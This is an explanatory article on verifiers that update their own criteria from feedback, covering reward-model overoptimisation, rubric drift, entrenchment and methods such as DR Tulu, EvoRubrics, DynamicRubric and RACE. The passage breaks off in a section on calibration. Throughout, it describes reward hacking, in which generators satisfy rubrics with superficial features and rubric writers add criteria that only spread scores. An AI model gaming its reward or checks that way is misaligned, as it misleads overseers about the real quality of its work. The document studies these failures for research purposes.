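# Verifiers that update their own rules from feedback: whether they can be kept stable

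## What a self-updating verifier is, and three meanings of "stable"

A verifier is a model, prompt or program that accepts, rejects or scores the outputs of another system, the generator. Examples include a test suite that runs against new code and a language model that marks essays against a list of requirements. Developers use verifiers to keep bad outputs away from users, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply the reward for training a generator by reinforcement learning. The rules a verifier applies are its criteria. Some are written in plain text, as a prompt, a checklist or a rubric (a list of criteria, often weighted, that yields a score). Others exist only as numbers, such as the weights of a trained model or the threshold above which a score counts as a pass.

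An ordinary verifier's criteria change only when a person edits them. A self-updating verifier has a procedure that changes its criteria using feedback about its verdicts or the outputs it judged. The people who wrote the original criteria could not foresee every kind of output, so some flaws in the criteria appear only in use. But the verifier's earlier verdicts partly shape how it is used, and therefore what the feedback contains.

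A software team might use one language model to write code and another to review it against a checklist. Every Friday, the team lists the week's bugs and the review comments that developers dismissed, and a script has the reviewer revise its checklist based on that list. The reviewer might add "every database query needs a time limit" after an outage and remove "variable names should be short" because nobody acts on it. The code-writing model is the generator, the reviewer is the verifier, the checklist holds the verifier's criteria, and the Friday list is the feedback.

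*Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, a release note from Cursor, describes a product of this kind. It is a code reviewer that turns reactions and replies to its comments, along with human reviewers' comments, into candidate rules. It promotes rules that gather support and disables those that stop being useful. Before that, Cursor staff improved the reviewer only through offline experiments. Now it reviews hundreds of thousands of code changes a day, and each serves as a natural experiment whose outcome is whether the developer acted on the report. This signal is plentiful and easy to collect, but it is an imperfect measure of how well the reviewer finds real bugs, since a developer under deadline may ignore a real bug and fix a trivial one that takes ten seconds.

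### The loop in five steps

In round t, Gₜ is the generator, Vₜ is the verifier's set of criteria, and Fₜ is the feedback. One round runs as follows.

1. The generator Gₜ produces outputs.
2. The verifier judges them by its current criteria Vₜ.
3. Feedback Fₜ arrives: bug reports, user reactions, test results, or the verdicts of another model.
4. An update rule U turns the old criteria and the feedback into new criteria, Vₜ₊₁ = U(Vₜ, Fₜ).
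5. The new verdicts shape the next outputs, either because the generator trains on them and becomes Gₜ₊₁, or because only accepted outputs go any further.

Fₜ depends on Vₜ as well as on events in the outside world, so step 4 differs from ordinary learning from data. First, verdicts determine which outputs can get feedback. For example, code that the reviewer rejected never ships, so it never crashes. Second, the generator adapts to the verdicts, so the outputs the verifier judges in March differ from the ones people tested it on in January.

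Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use a similar notation for self-improving systems in general. An updater proposes candidate changes to the system's state, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the system commits the chosen change. Their formula does not assume that an accepted change improves anything. They add that when the evaluator itself changes, developers have to track its changes as part of the evolving system.

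*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats this as the main dividing line in the field. The first group contains systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator, a process the survey describes as convergent and open to evaluation. The second contains systems that also modify the criteria of improvement and have no fixed external anchor, which the survey calls "divergent in principle". Nearly all the surveyed papers fall in the first group. Despite the word "divergent", a system in the second group can still settle on a set of criteria, and those criteria can be wrong.

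### Convergence, consistency and validity

Such a loop can be called stable in three senses. Convergence means successive versions of the verifier stop changing. Consistency means successive versions give the same verdicts on the same stored outputs. Validity means the verdicts agree with the standard the verifier was meant to apply.

An invented example shows how the three meanings differ. The team keeps 100 old pieces of code, each with a true label of "accept" or "reject", and runs every version of the reviewer on all of them.

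| Version | Verdicts changed since the previous version | Verdicts unchanged | Agreement with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 80 |
| 1 | 12 | 88 | 76 |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 73 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 73 |

With only two possible verdicts, every changed verdict either corrects a mistake or introduces one. Version 1 corrected 4 mistakes and introduced 8. Version 2 corrected 1 and introduced 4. In the third round the update rule returned the checklist unchanged, so the loop had converged. Accuracy had by then fallen 7 points, but a team that watched only the changes would see consistency climb from 88 to 95 to 100 per cent and might well conclude that the reviewer was improving. Only the last column shows the decline, and filling it in requires an anchor, a set of labels that the loop cannot alter.

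Consistency limits how fast validity can change, but not how much it can change over time. If 5 verdicts change, agreement with the labels can shift by at most 5. A reviewer that changes one of the 100 verdicts each week, always from right to wrong, is 99 per cent consistent at every weekly check, but after a year it agrees with the labels on 52 fewer verdicts.

Convergence and consistency also differ. A rewritten checklist may produce the same 100 verdicts as the old one and still judge next month's code differently. Conversely, a language model that samples its answers at random can reverse a verdict even when its prompt hasn't changed.

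Research on language models as judges makes the same distinction for a single, unchanging judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges that agree with themselves almost perfectly on repeated runs, with a reliability coefficient above 0.95, but have severe position bias, a preference for whichever of two answers is in a particular position. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the answer in position A is perfectly consistent but ignores what the answers say. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states the general proposition that reliability and validity place no bound on each other.

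The same work gives a reason to be cautious about the last column of the table. Scorers that were blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public data sets. Agreement with labels is therefore evidence of validity only to the extent that the labels capture the standard, and a score of 73 out of 100 may be much less impressive than it looks. Labels can also become outdated, or shift as they are made, because human graders tend to revise their criteria while grading. Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that is grounded, honest, diverse and stable but keeps optimising an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. In their view, this can't be detected from any of the quantities a loop tracks about itself, only from a vantage point outside the loop's own criteria.

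### Why freezing the verifier is no full answer

Freezing a verifier prevents updates from making it worse, and this works as long as the kind of outputs it checks doesn't change. It fails when developers optimise a generator against the frozen verifier, because the generator then moves towards whatever the verifier scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement, made with models of the GPT-3 generation. It studied reward models, which are verifiers that output a number predicting which answers people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements the researchers wanted, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters,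 on those labels, then optimised a generator against a frozen proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to change the generator's weights. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the generator from its starting point. If π(y) is the probability that the optimised generator gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability at the start, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the generator produces more answers that were very unlikely at the start. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

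With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues doubt the reinforcement learning formula very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

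Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy would then keep scoring longer answers higher, and the generator would keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall, because if the proxy score were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, the true score would lag behind the proxy score but keep rising.

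Training against written criteria, with a current language model as the judge, produces the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a cheap model as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family also graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the rubric being fixed. A criterion that earns the same reward at every step is a stable target, and a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the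 content. The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias in it could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rises, but errors that change along with the trained model could, and Yang and colleagues concede that comparing the curves alone does not rule them out.

As a remedy, they left the rubric unchanged and scored each step on a random subset of its criteria. On science questions, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 18.0 when about 30 per cent of the criteria were dropped, and to 16.4 when about 50 per cent were. So varying the criteria helps somewhat even when no feedback guides the changes, but most of the decline remains.

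How soon the decline begins depends heavily on the verifier. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same medical training with a weak and a strong verifier, both frozen. With the weak verifier, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong one it was still improving at the last checkpoint. By this measure, a good frozen verifier may be enough for a training run of limited length. The strong verifier did not fix defects in the rubric, however. Even with it, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one and rated its answers higher for factual correctness and conciseness.

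*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a proxy can be optimised given the amount of data it was trained on. In this model the achievable gain grows like √min(K, log M), where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M. For the smallest proxies, the results could not distinguish √log M from log M, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Either way, adding data brings small returns. Under √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent, so labelling a large dataset once and then freezing the verifier is an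 inefficient way to make room for more optimisation.

The formulas of Gao and colleagues also show what updating could add. Let developers cover the distance d in k equal legs and train a new proxy on fresh human labels for each. Under reinforcement learning every leg contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k legs together give

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from refreshing is βd log k. This assumes that distances add up and that α and β stay the same from leg to leg, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the legs become too short. For a self-updating verifier, the main concern is whether α and β stay constant. That requires each new proxy to be as sound as the one before, which is plausible when people outside the loop supply the labels but much less plausible when the feedback comes from the verifier's own earlier verdicts.

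### Drift, feedback hacking and entrenchment

Drift is a change in criteria over successive updates that lowers validity. For example, hurried developers dismiss three weeks of warnings about unchecked user input, the reviewer drops that item from its list, and exploitable code starts to pass. Gong and colleagues use "evaluator drift" more broadly, for any change in the criteria. The narrower sense is more useful here because the broader one also counts desirable changes, such as correcting a bad rule, as drift.

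Feedback hacking means raising the feedback score without improving what the score was meant to measure. A generator does this when a criterion asks for a diagnosis and the reason for it, and the verifier gives full credit to an answer with only the diagnosis. In about a third of the 53,447 wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the verifier made this type of mistake, accepting one of two required elements. During training with their weak verifier, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. A verifier can also hack its feedback. If a code reviewer keeps the rules that developers act on, it could end up reporting little except spelling mistakes, which developers fix at once. The more common term, reward hacking, usually refers to the generator alone, and some definitions are stricter. Wang, Tian and colleagues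 (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, require that the true objective get worse while the proxy reward rises.

Entrenchment occurs when the loop's verdicts block the evidence that would correct its criteria. Once the reviewer rejects all code that uses a certain library, no such code ships, so no Friday list can show that the library was safe.

Which errors become entrenched depends on which ones the feedback can reveal. Bug reports reveal code that the reviewer wrongly accepted, but not code it wrongly rejected. Reactions to review comments reveal false alarms, because people complain about them, but not missed bugs, which have no comment to react to. A team that collects both kinds of feedback can catch some errors that either kind alone would miss. Gong and colleagues warn that an evaluator's blind spots may grow stronger over the rounds if its revisions rest on outputs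 it selected earlier. Wang and colleagues make a related claim, as part of a hypothesis, that evaluators and generators which adapt to each other often stabilise shared blind spots instead of removing them. Both works are surveys. The mechanism would still explain the last row of the invented table. When evidence against a mistaken rule can no longer arrive, the update rule leaves the mistake in place, and the count of changed verdicts drops to zero.

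## Rewriting written criteria from experience

Written criteria are the easiest part of a verifier to change, because the update rule only has to produce new text. People who grade outputs by hand also rewrite their criteria, often for good reasons, so changing them is not in itself a fault.

### Criteria that people revise by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners who had already built products on language models write checks for a model's outputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to write the checks, thinking aloud as they worked.

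They used EvalGen, the researchers' own tool, in which a language model suggests criteria and the user edits them, deletes them or adds others. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for a grading model. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion the tool keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

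The participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked them out by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this only of most entities. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable at all.

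Criteria drift in this sense covers any revision prompted by grading, so it is broader than drift as defined earlier, which lowers validity. The hashtag case looks like learning, since the outputs exposed a gap in the participant's standard. The proper-noun case is harder to classify, because the two participants may have realised that their rule was too strict for the purpose, or they may have relaxed it to match what GPT-3.5 could do. A count of changed criteria would not distinguish between these explanations.

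One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, despite not believing it was bad. A team that used those marks as an anchor would be holding its verifier to a standard the grader had already given up.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stabilized in longer sessions, because participants had changed them to fit the outputs, and a new model or prompt brings new outputs. The evidence for this is thin. The study covered nine people in one session each, only three reopened the tool for a second round, and nobody tracked the checks in real use. It shows that criteria change a lot at first, but not whether they still change after a thousand outputs.

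A separate test suggests that having people choose the criteria can help. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria automatically. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks, based on human-chosen criteria, caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49 per cent. Both wrongly failed 39 per cent of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both caught a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks.

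### A judge that edits its own instructions

Learning While Evaluating, the method in *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), has a language model revise its own judging criteria without help from people. It uses no labels, test results or user reactions. The model picks the better of two answers and keeps its general advice on how to evaluate in a text called the meta-prompt. For each new pair, it uses the meta-prompt to write instructions for that pair, picks an answer, and then criticises its own judgment. After every four pairs, it rewrites the meta-prompt to include what it has noted. One revision told the model to weigh how much each error matters to the answer as a whole.

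A selective variant updates the meta-prompt only on doubtful cases. It first judges every pair twice with a plain, fixed prompt, reversing the order of the answers the second time. If both passes favour the same answer, the verdict stands. The full method then runs only on the pairs whose verdict flipped.

Jwa and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers to questions about images, where the better answer in each pair was known. They used all 1,247 pairs in VLRewardBench and 1,000 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench. They reported how often the judge chose the same answer when the order was swapped, and how often it chose the better answer in both orders. The difference between these two figures is the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders.

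| Benchmark | Judge | Right in both orders (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) | Verdict depends on order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLRewardBench | Plain prompt | 52.9 | 27.2 | 19.9 |
| VLRewardBench | Full updating | 64.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| VLRewardBench | Selective updating | 64.8 | 29.2 | 6.0 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Plain prompt | 74.7 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Full updating | 72.7 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
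| Multimodal RewardBench | Selective updating | 80.8 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

Selective updating made most of the order-dependent verdicts consistent, and usually correct. On VLRewardBench, about 12 pairs in 100 became right in both orders and 2 became wrong in both. It could not correct the 27 in 100 that the plain judge got wrong in both orders, because a consistent mistake never triggers an update. Jwa and colleagues name these "consistent but wrong" cases as a limitation and say that finding them would require true labels.

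Full updating corrects some of these mistakes, cutting them from 27 per cent to 16 on VLRewardBench. On the other benchmark, it left the judge slightly worse than the plain prompt on every measure while processing 10.9 times as much text, compared with 3.9 times for the selective version. Self-generated feedback can therefore correct confident errors or add new ones, and a team without labels couldn't tell which was happening. The selective version is safer mainly because it leaves most verdicts alone.

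Labels do not guarantee a better result. TextGrad, which uses labelled examples to optimise a single prompt, did worse than the selective method on both benchmarks, judging 61.5 and 74.1 per cent of pairs correctly in both orders. The gain from selective updating depends on the judge. On VLRewardBench, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70 to 74 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 33 to 65 per cent. Claude had often changed its verdict with the order. With Qwen3-VL, a large open model, the updated meta-prompt often failed to produce usable instructions.

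### Why rubric writers earn reward for separating answers

When a verifier also trains a generator, its criteria have a second job, which is to produce differences in score. Several of the systems below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to one prompt, the verifier scores them, and an answer with score r receives the advantage

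A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and ε is a tiny constant. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. This tends to happen more often as the generator improves, because all its answers come to satisfy broad criteria such as "is clear".

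*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) states the argument mathematically. If training moves a small probability δ from answer j to answer i, the expected score changes by δ(E(i) − E(j)), where E is the verifier's score. Only the gap between scores matters, so the rubric has to keep giving different scores to the answers the current generator writes. However, a wider gap speeds up training toward whichever answer the verifier scores higher, even if that answer is worse.

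### DR Tulu: adding criteria and pruning them by spread

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) applied evolving rubrics to deep research, where a model searches the web and scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. Each question has its own rubric, and a judge model marks the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The score is the weighted sum of the marks divided by the sum of the positive weights.

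1. Before training, a search engine retrieves documents on the question, and a language model uses them to write an initial set of criteria. These stay in the rubric throughout.
2. At each training step, the generator writes several reports on the question.
3. The rubric writer receives the question, the reports, the search results behind them and the current rubric. It adds positive criteria for strengths or new facts that the rubric does not yet cover, and negative criteria for faults that recur across the reports.
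4. The judge scores the reports, and GRPO updates the generator.
5. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Step 3 lets the loop respond to feedback hacking. If the generator starts copying its sources word for word to raise its citation score, the rubric writer can add a criterion that penalises copying. The loop gets outside evidence from search results, both those retrieved before training and those the generator finds during training.

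The finished model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 65.6 points on four deep research benchmarks, compared with 50.0 for the best earlier open model and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Much of that lead did not come from evolving rubrics. Imitating research sessions by GPT-5 had already brought the model to 53.9 before reinforcement learning began. When Shao and colleagues removed the evolving rubrics and kept the initial ones, the average fell by up to 2 points, and the gap between the two versions widened as training went on.

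They also measured how much search results contribute to fixed rubrics. Training for 500 steps raised the score from 54.7 points to 56.7 with criteria written from search results, to 55.6 with criteria written without them, and to 54.8 with one general prompt for all questions. The verifier did not need to be a stronger model. Training for 1,000 steps added 5.7 points when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and a smaller version of it was the judge, and 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model that training started from, did both.

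### EvoRubrics: a trained opponent for the generator

In DR Tulu the rubric writer follows a prompt and never learns. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train it alongside the generator, at every step, whereas some earlier methods replaced the rubric only at the end of an epoch, a full pass through the training data. The two share one base model, with a separate small set of added weights for each role. At each step the generator writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a separate judge model scores every answer by every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward combines four terms with equal weight:

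- **Discrimination:** the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the answers.
- **Diversity:** how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- **Alignment:** how similar it is to an existing reference rubric, which the judge rates from 0 to 10 and the system divides by 10.
- **Constructiveness:** how much the answers improve, as measured by the reference rubric, when the generator revises them to suit the new one.

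The rubric writer gains by finding criteria that some answers fail, and the generator gains by meeting them. The outside evidence is the reference rubrics from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 of its cases and tested on 1,000 hard ones. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter generator earned 36.6 per cent of the available points, against 27.8 per cent after training directly on the reference rubrics. For an 8-billion-parameter generator, the figures were 42.3 and 38.3 per cent.

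These comparisons used the same judge model to score answers in training and testing, so the test could not reveal whether answers merely suited that judge. Each experiment ran only once. Even an untrained rubric writer produced better results than the reference rubrics, so some of the gain came from using criteria written by the generator's own base model rather than from updating them.

### DynamicRubric: criteria written after seeing the answers

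DynamicRubric's rubric writer reads a group of the generator's current answers, then writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen model applies these criteria. Each round first trains the rubric writer on answers from the current generator, then holds the rubric writer fixed and trains the generator on the resulting scores. This is a bilevel problem, in which the solution to one optimisation is an input to the other.

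If a share pₘ of the answers passes criterion m, and the criterion has weight wₘ, the rubric writer's reward for separating answers is

R = Σ wₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ) / Σ wₘ.

A criterion contributes nothing to the reward R if all the answers pass or all fail, and it contributes most when exactly half pass. The paper points out that this reward is flawed because reversing every yes and no leaves R unchanged, even though the worst answer then scores highest.

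The remedy is an anchor, a stored list of answers in a known order of quality. The rubric writer sees only the generator's current answers, and the system then applies its criteria to the stored ones. With Sᵢ for the score of the answer in place i, the anchor reward adds up

log s(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / ((j − i) · 2^(i−1))

over all pairs in which answer i ranks above answer j. Here s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the reward rises when better answers score higher. The divisor gives most weight to the top of the list and to answers close together in rank. A setting λ fixes how much the anchor counts relative to R.

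In experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, this method trained generators better than either a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics written by a 235-billion-parameter model. WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day, now answers with a model trained this way. In tests against the previous model, people searched more, stayed longer and showed more positive behaviour. These results measure engagement, and people may also search more because the first answer was poor.

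The paper also derives a lower bound on the average score gap in favour of better answers, equal to a weighted sum of the two rewards plus a residual. The residual can change from round to round, and if it falls as the generator moves away from the stored answers, the bound guarantees little.

### RACE: updating only when the rubric stops working

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, ask when a rubric needs updating. They first examined the fixed schedule of an earlier system, EvoLM, which trains the generator for 50 steps and then the rubric writer for 50. Up to step 800, between 27 and 32 per cent of test prompts had answers that all received the same score. By step 1,000 this share had risen to 44 per cent, even though the rubrics were generally better formed than at the start.

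RACE uses one 8-billion-parameter model as both generator and rubric writer, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge. The generator writes eight answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. If the scores differ enough, RACE uses the group to train the generator. If they barely differ, it measures how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. It ignores the group if the answers are nearly identical. If the answers vary, it treats the similar scores as a failure of the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, along with the gap m_old between their scores.

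Once enough groups combine high scores with little spread, training switches to the rubric writer. It switches back when the rubric writer's reward stops improving. If a new rubric gives the stored pair a gap of m, counted as positive when it keeps the old order, the rubric earns

m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

This calculation uses no labels, so the old rubric determines which answer counts as better. If it ranked the pair in the wrong order, the reward penalises a new rubric that corrects the mistake. If it scored the two answers equally, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the "better" one, and the reward then favours an arbitrary order. A tie can also be the right verdict. Two correct proofs that use different methods differ in wording and meaning but deserve the same score, and RACE would treat that tie as a rubric failure.

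Even so, the generator averaged 73.0 across eight benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues kept the sorting of groups but went back to fixed alternation, the average dropped to 71.3, so the timing of updates seems to matter. About a quarter of groups were still tied, but their share did not keep growing. The criteria also became more concrete. Bare labels of 40 characters or fewer fell from 20.9 to 9.9 per cent of all criteria.

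### How an irrelevant criterion earns reward

A rubric writer rewarded for telling answers apart can earn that reward with criteria unrelated to quality. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router. Answer A names the right button, while Answer B names the wrong one but opens with a greeting. Both answers meet the rubric's only criterion, "uses plain language", and the rubric writer may add a second criterion of equal weight.

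| Added criterion | Score of A | Score of B | Standard deviation | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Names the right button" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1 | −1 |
| "Opens with a greeting" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 | +1 |

The two additions are equally good when judged by spread, even though one trains the generator to be correct and the other trains it to include a greeting. Adding the greeting criterion is feedback hacking by the verifier, which can happen without intent because training reinforces whichever criteria produce spread.

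Giving the greeting a smaller weight hardly helps. If plain language has weight 5 and the greeting weight 1, plain answers score 0.83 without the greeting and 1 with it, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.083. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. When a trivial criterion alone separates a group of answers, it determines everything the generator learns from that prompt. Such groups become more common as the generator improves and the sensible criteria stop separating its answers.

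DR Tulu's pruning step has no term for direction, so it would keep either criterion. For protection, DR Tulu relies on its initial criteria, which pruning can't remove, and on the search results that the rubric writer receives. Pruning by the spread of scores can also discard useful criteria. If a penalty for invented sources works so well that no report contains any, every report gets the same score on that criterion and the system deletes it. If invented sources reappear, the rubric writer has to detect the problem again.

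In EvoRubrics, adding the greeting criterion raises the discrimination term by 0.25. The alignment term is a similarity rating out of 10, divided by 10. Leaving diversity and constructiveness aside, adding the greeting therefore raises the total as long as it lowers the similarity rating by less than 2.5 points. A copy of a long reference rubric with one odd criterion added would probably still look quite similar to the original.

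DynamicRubric's anchor does better in this example, at least at first. Suppose the stored list holds two answers, one naming the right button and one the wrong button, both in plain language and without a greeting. Adding the button criterion gives them scores of 1 and 0.5 and an anchor reward of log s(0.5) = −0.47. Adding the greeting criterion instead gives both a score of 0.5 and an anchor reward of log s(0) = −0.69, so the rubric writer gets a higher reward for adding the button criterion.

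Suppose the generator has improved, and all its answers name the right button. The rubric's criteria, plain language and naming the button, no longer separate the current answers. Adding a greeting criterion that half of them meet raises R from 0 to 0.083. It also narrows the score gap between the stored answers from 0.5 to 0.33, which lowers the anchor reward from −0.47 to −0.54. Adding the criterion therefore increases the total reward whenever λ is below about 1.26. An anchor of old answers thus offers the least protection once the generator has improved beyond them, unless developers add newer answers or give the anchor a large weight.

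### Tests against independent preferences

Testing whether a rubric picks the better answer on labelled examples not used in its training can expose irrelevant criteria. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did this with two sets of examples, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. With the small judge model used in training, RACE's rubrics scored 35.0 on JudgeBench and 49.2 on RewardBench 2, compared with 32.2 and 46.0 for EvoLM's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, RACE's scored 62.2 and 65.7, and EvoLM's 57.9 and 63.4. RACE led with both judges, so its advantage did not come only from quirks of the small model. But both systems train their rubric writers to distinguish between answers, so RACE's lead doesn't show how many irrelevant criteria either has picked up.

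In DynamicRubric, a trained rubric writer with 8 billion parameters predicted preferences better than an untrained one with 32 billion. This is encouraging for a method with an anchor, but a rubric that predicts preferences well on average can still contain a few useless criteria.

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu's reports on benchmarks whose rubrics people had written or checked. Within a single training run, benchmark scores were usually higher when the training reward was higher, but across runs the models with the highest training reward were not always the best. Shao and colleagues suspect that some models had adapted to the particular judge used in training, or that the benchmarks measured things the training rubrics did not cover. Either way, a team that chose between finished models by training reward could pick the wrong one.

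Ding and colleagues tested the EvoRubrics rubric writer on RubricBench, where the task is to choose the preferred answer of a pair. After joint training, the 4-billion-parameter version chose correctly 51.9 per cent of the time, up from 50.7, and the 8-billion version 52.4 per cent, up from 50.8. Random guessing would score about 50. The rubric writer had become much better at producing rewards that raised HealthBench scores, but only slightly better at recognising which answer people prefer. The small improvement on RubricBench may be partly because training used only medical cases, while RubricBench covers general subjects.

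Ding and colleagues also ran the 4-billion-parameter version without reference rubrics, dropping the alignment term and measuring constructiveness by the new rubric itself. The generator still scored 34.0 per cent on HealthBench, close to the 36.6 per cent of the version anchored to reference rubrics. On a second medical benchmark, however, its score fell from 45.7 per cent before joint training to 41.7, while the anchored version's rose to 60.5. On an instruction-following test, its score fell from 38.8 to 34.5, while the anchored version's rose to 53.9.

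The paper concludes that the unanchored rubric writer had drifted towards safety criteria, because it chose correctly on 53.8 per cent of RubricBench's safety pairs, against 28.8 per cent for the original base model. But the paper also reports that the model had already reached 57.5 per cent on those pairs after the supervised training that preceded the joint training, so the lean towards safety was probably there before the loop began. The losses on the other benchmarks are harder to explain away, but evolving the criteria may not have caused them, since training on the fixed reference rubrics led to losses of about the same size.

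## Confidence scores and learning from outcomes

Feedback can change a verifier without changing its written criteria. If the verifier attaches a confidence to each verdict, an update can raise or lower that confidence, or move the threshold above which an output passes. A code reviewer might estimate a 70 per cent chance that a change is safe, let it through, and adjust its estimate for similar changes once the team knows whether the code crashed. Whether this helps depends on how well the confidence predicts correctness and which outcomes the team sees.

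### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to end its answer with a probability, such as 0.85. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of the answer, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so software can look up the probability the model gave to "accept" when it wrote its verdict. But if the model has just written "so the code is safe", "accept" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities exceed 0.999 when a judge gives its verdict in a structured format, and that many commercial models don't reveal them.

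A team can also run the verifier several times with random sampling and count the votes. If eight of ten runs accept, the confidence is 0.8. This measures consistency, so a mistake the verifier makes on every run gets a confidence of 1. Jwa and colleagues included a majority vote of five runs among the baselines for their self-editing judge. Accuracy went from 62.9 per cent with one run to 62.7 with five on VLRewardBench, and from 80.8 to 82.8 on Multimodal RewardBench. The extra runs took five times as much computation and seldom corrected a wrong verdict.

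### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of all the verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated verifier gets 80 per cent right. Take 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
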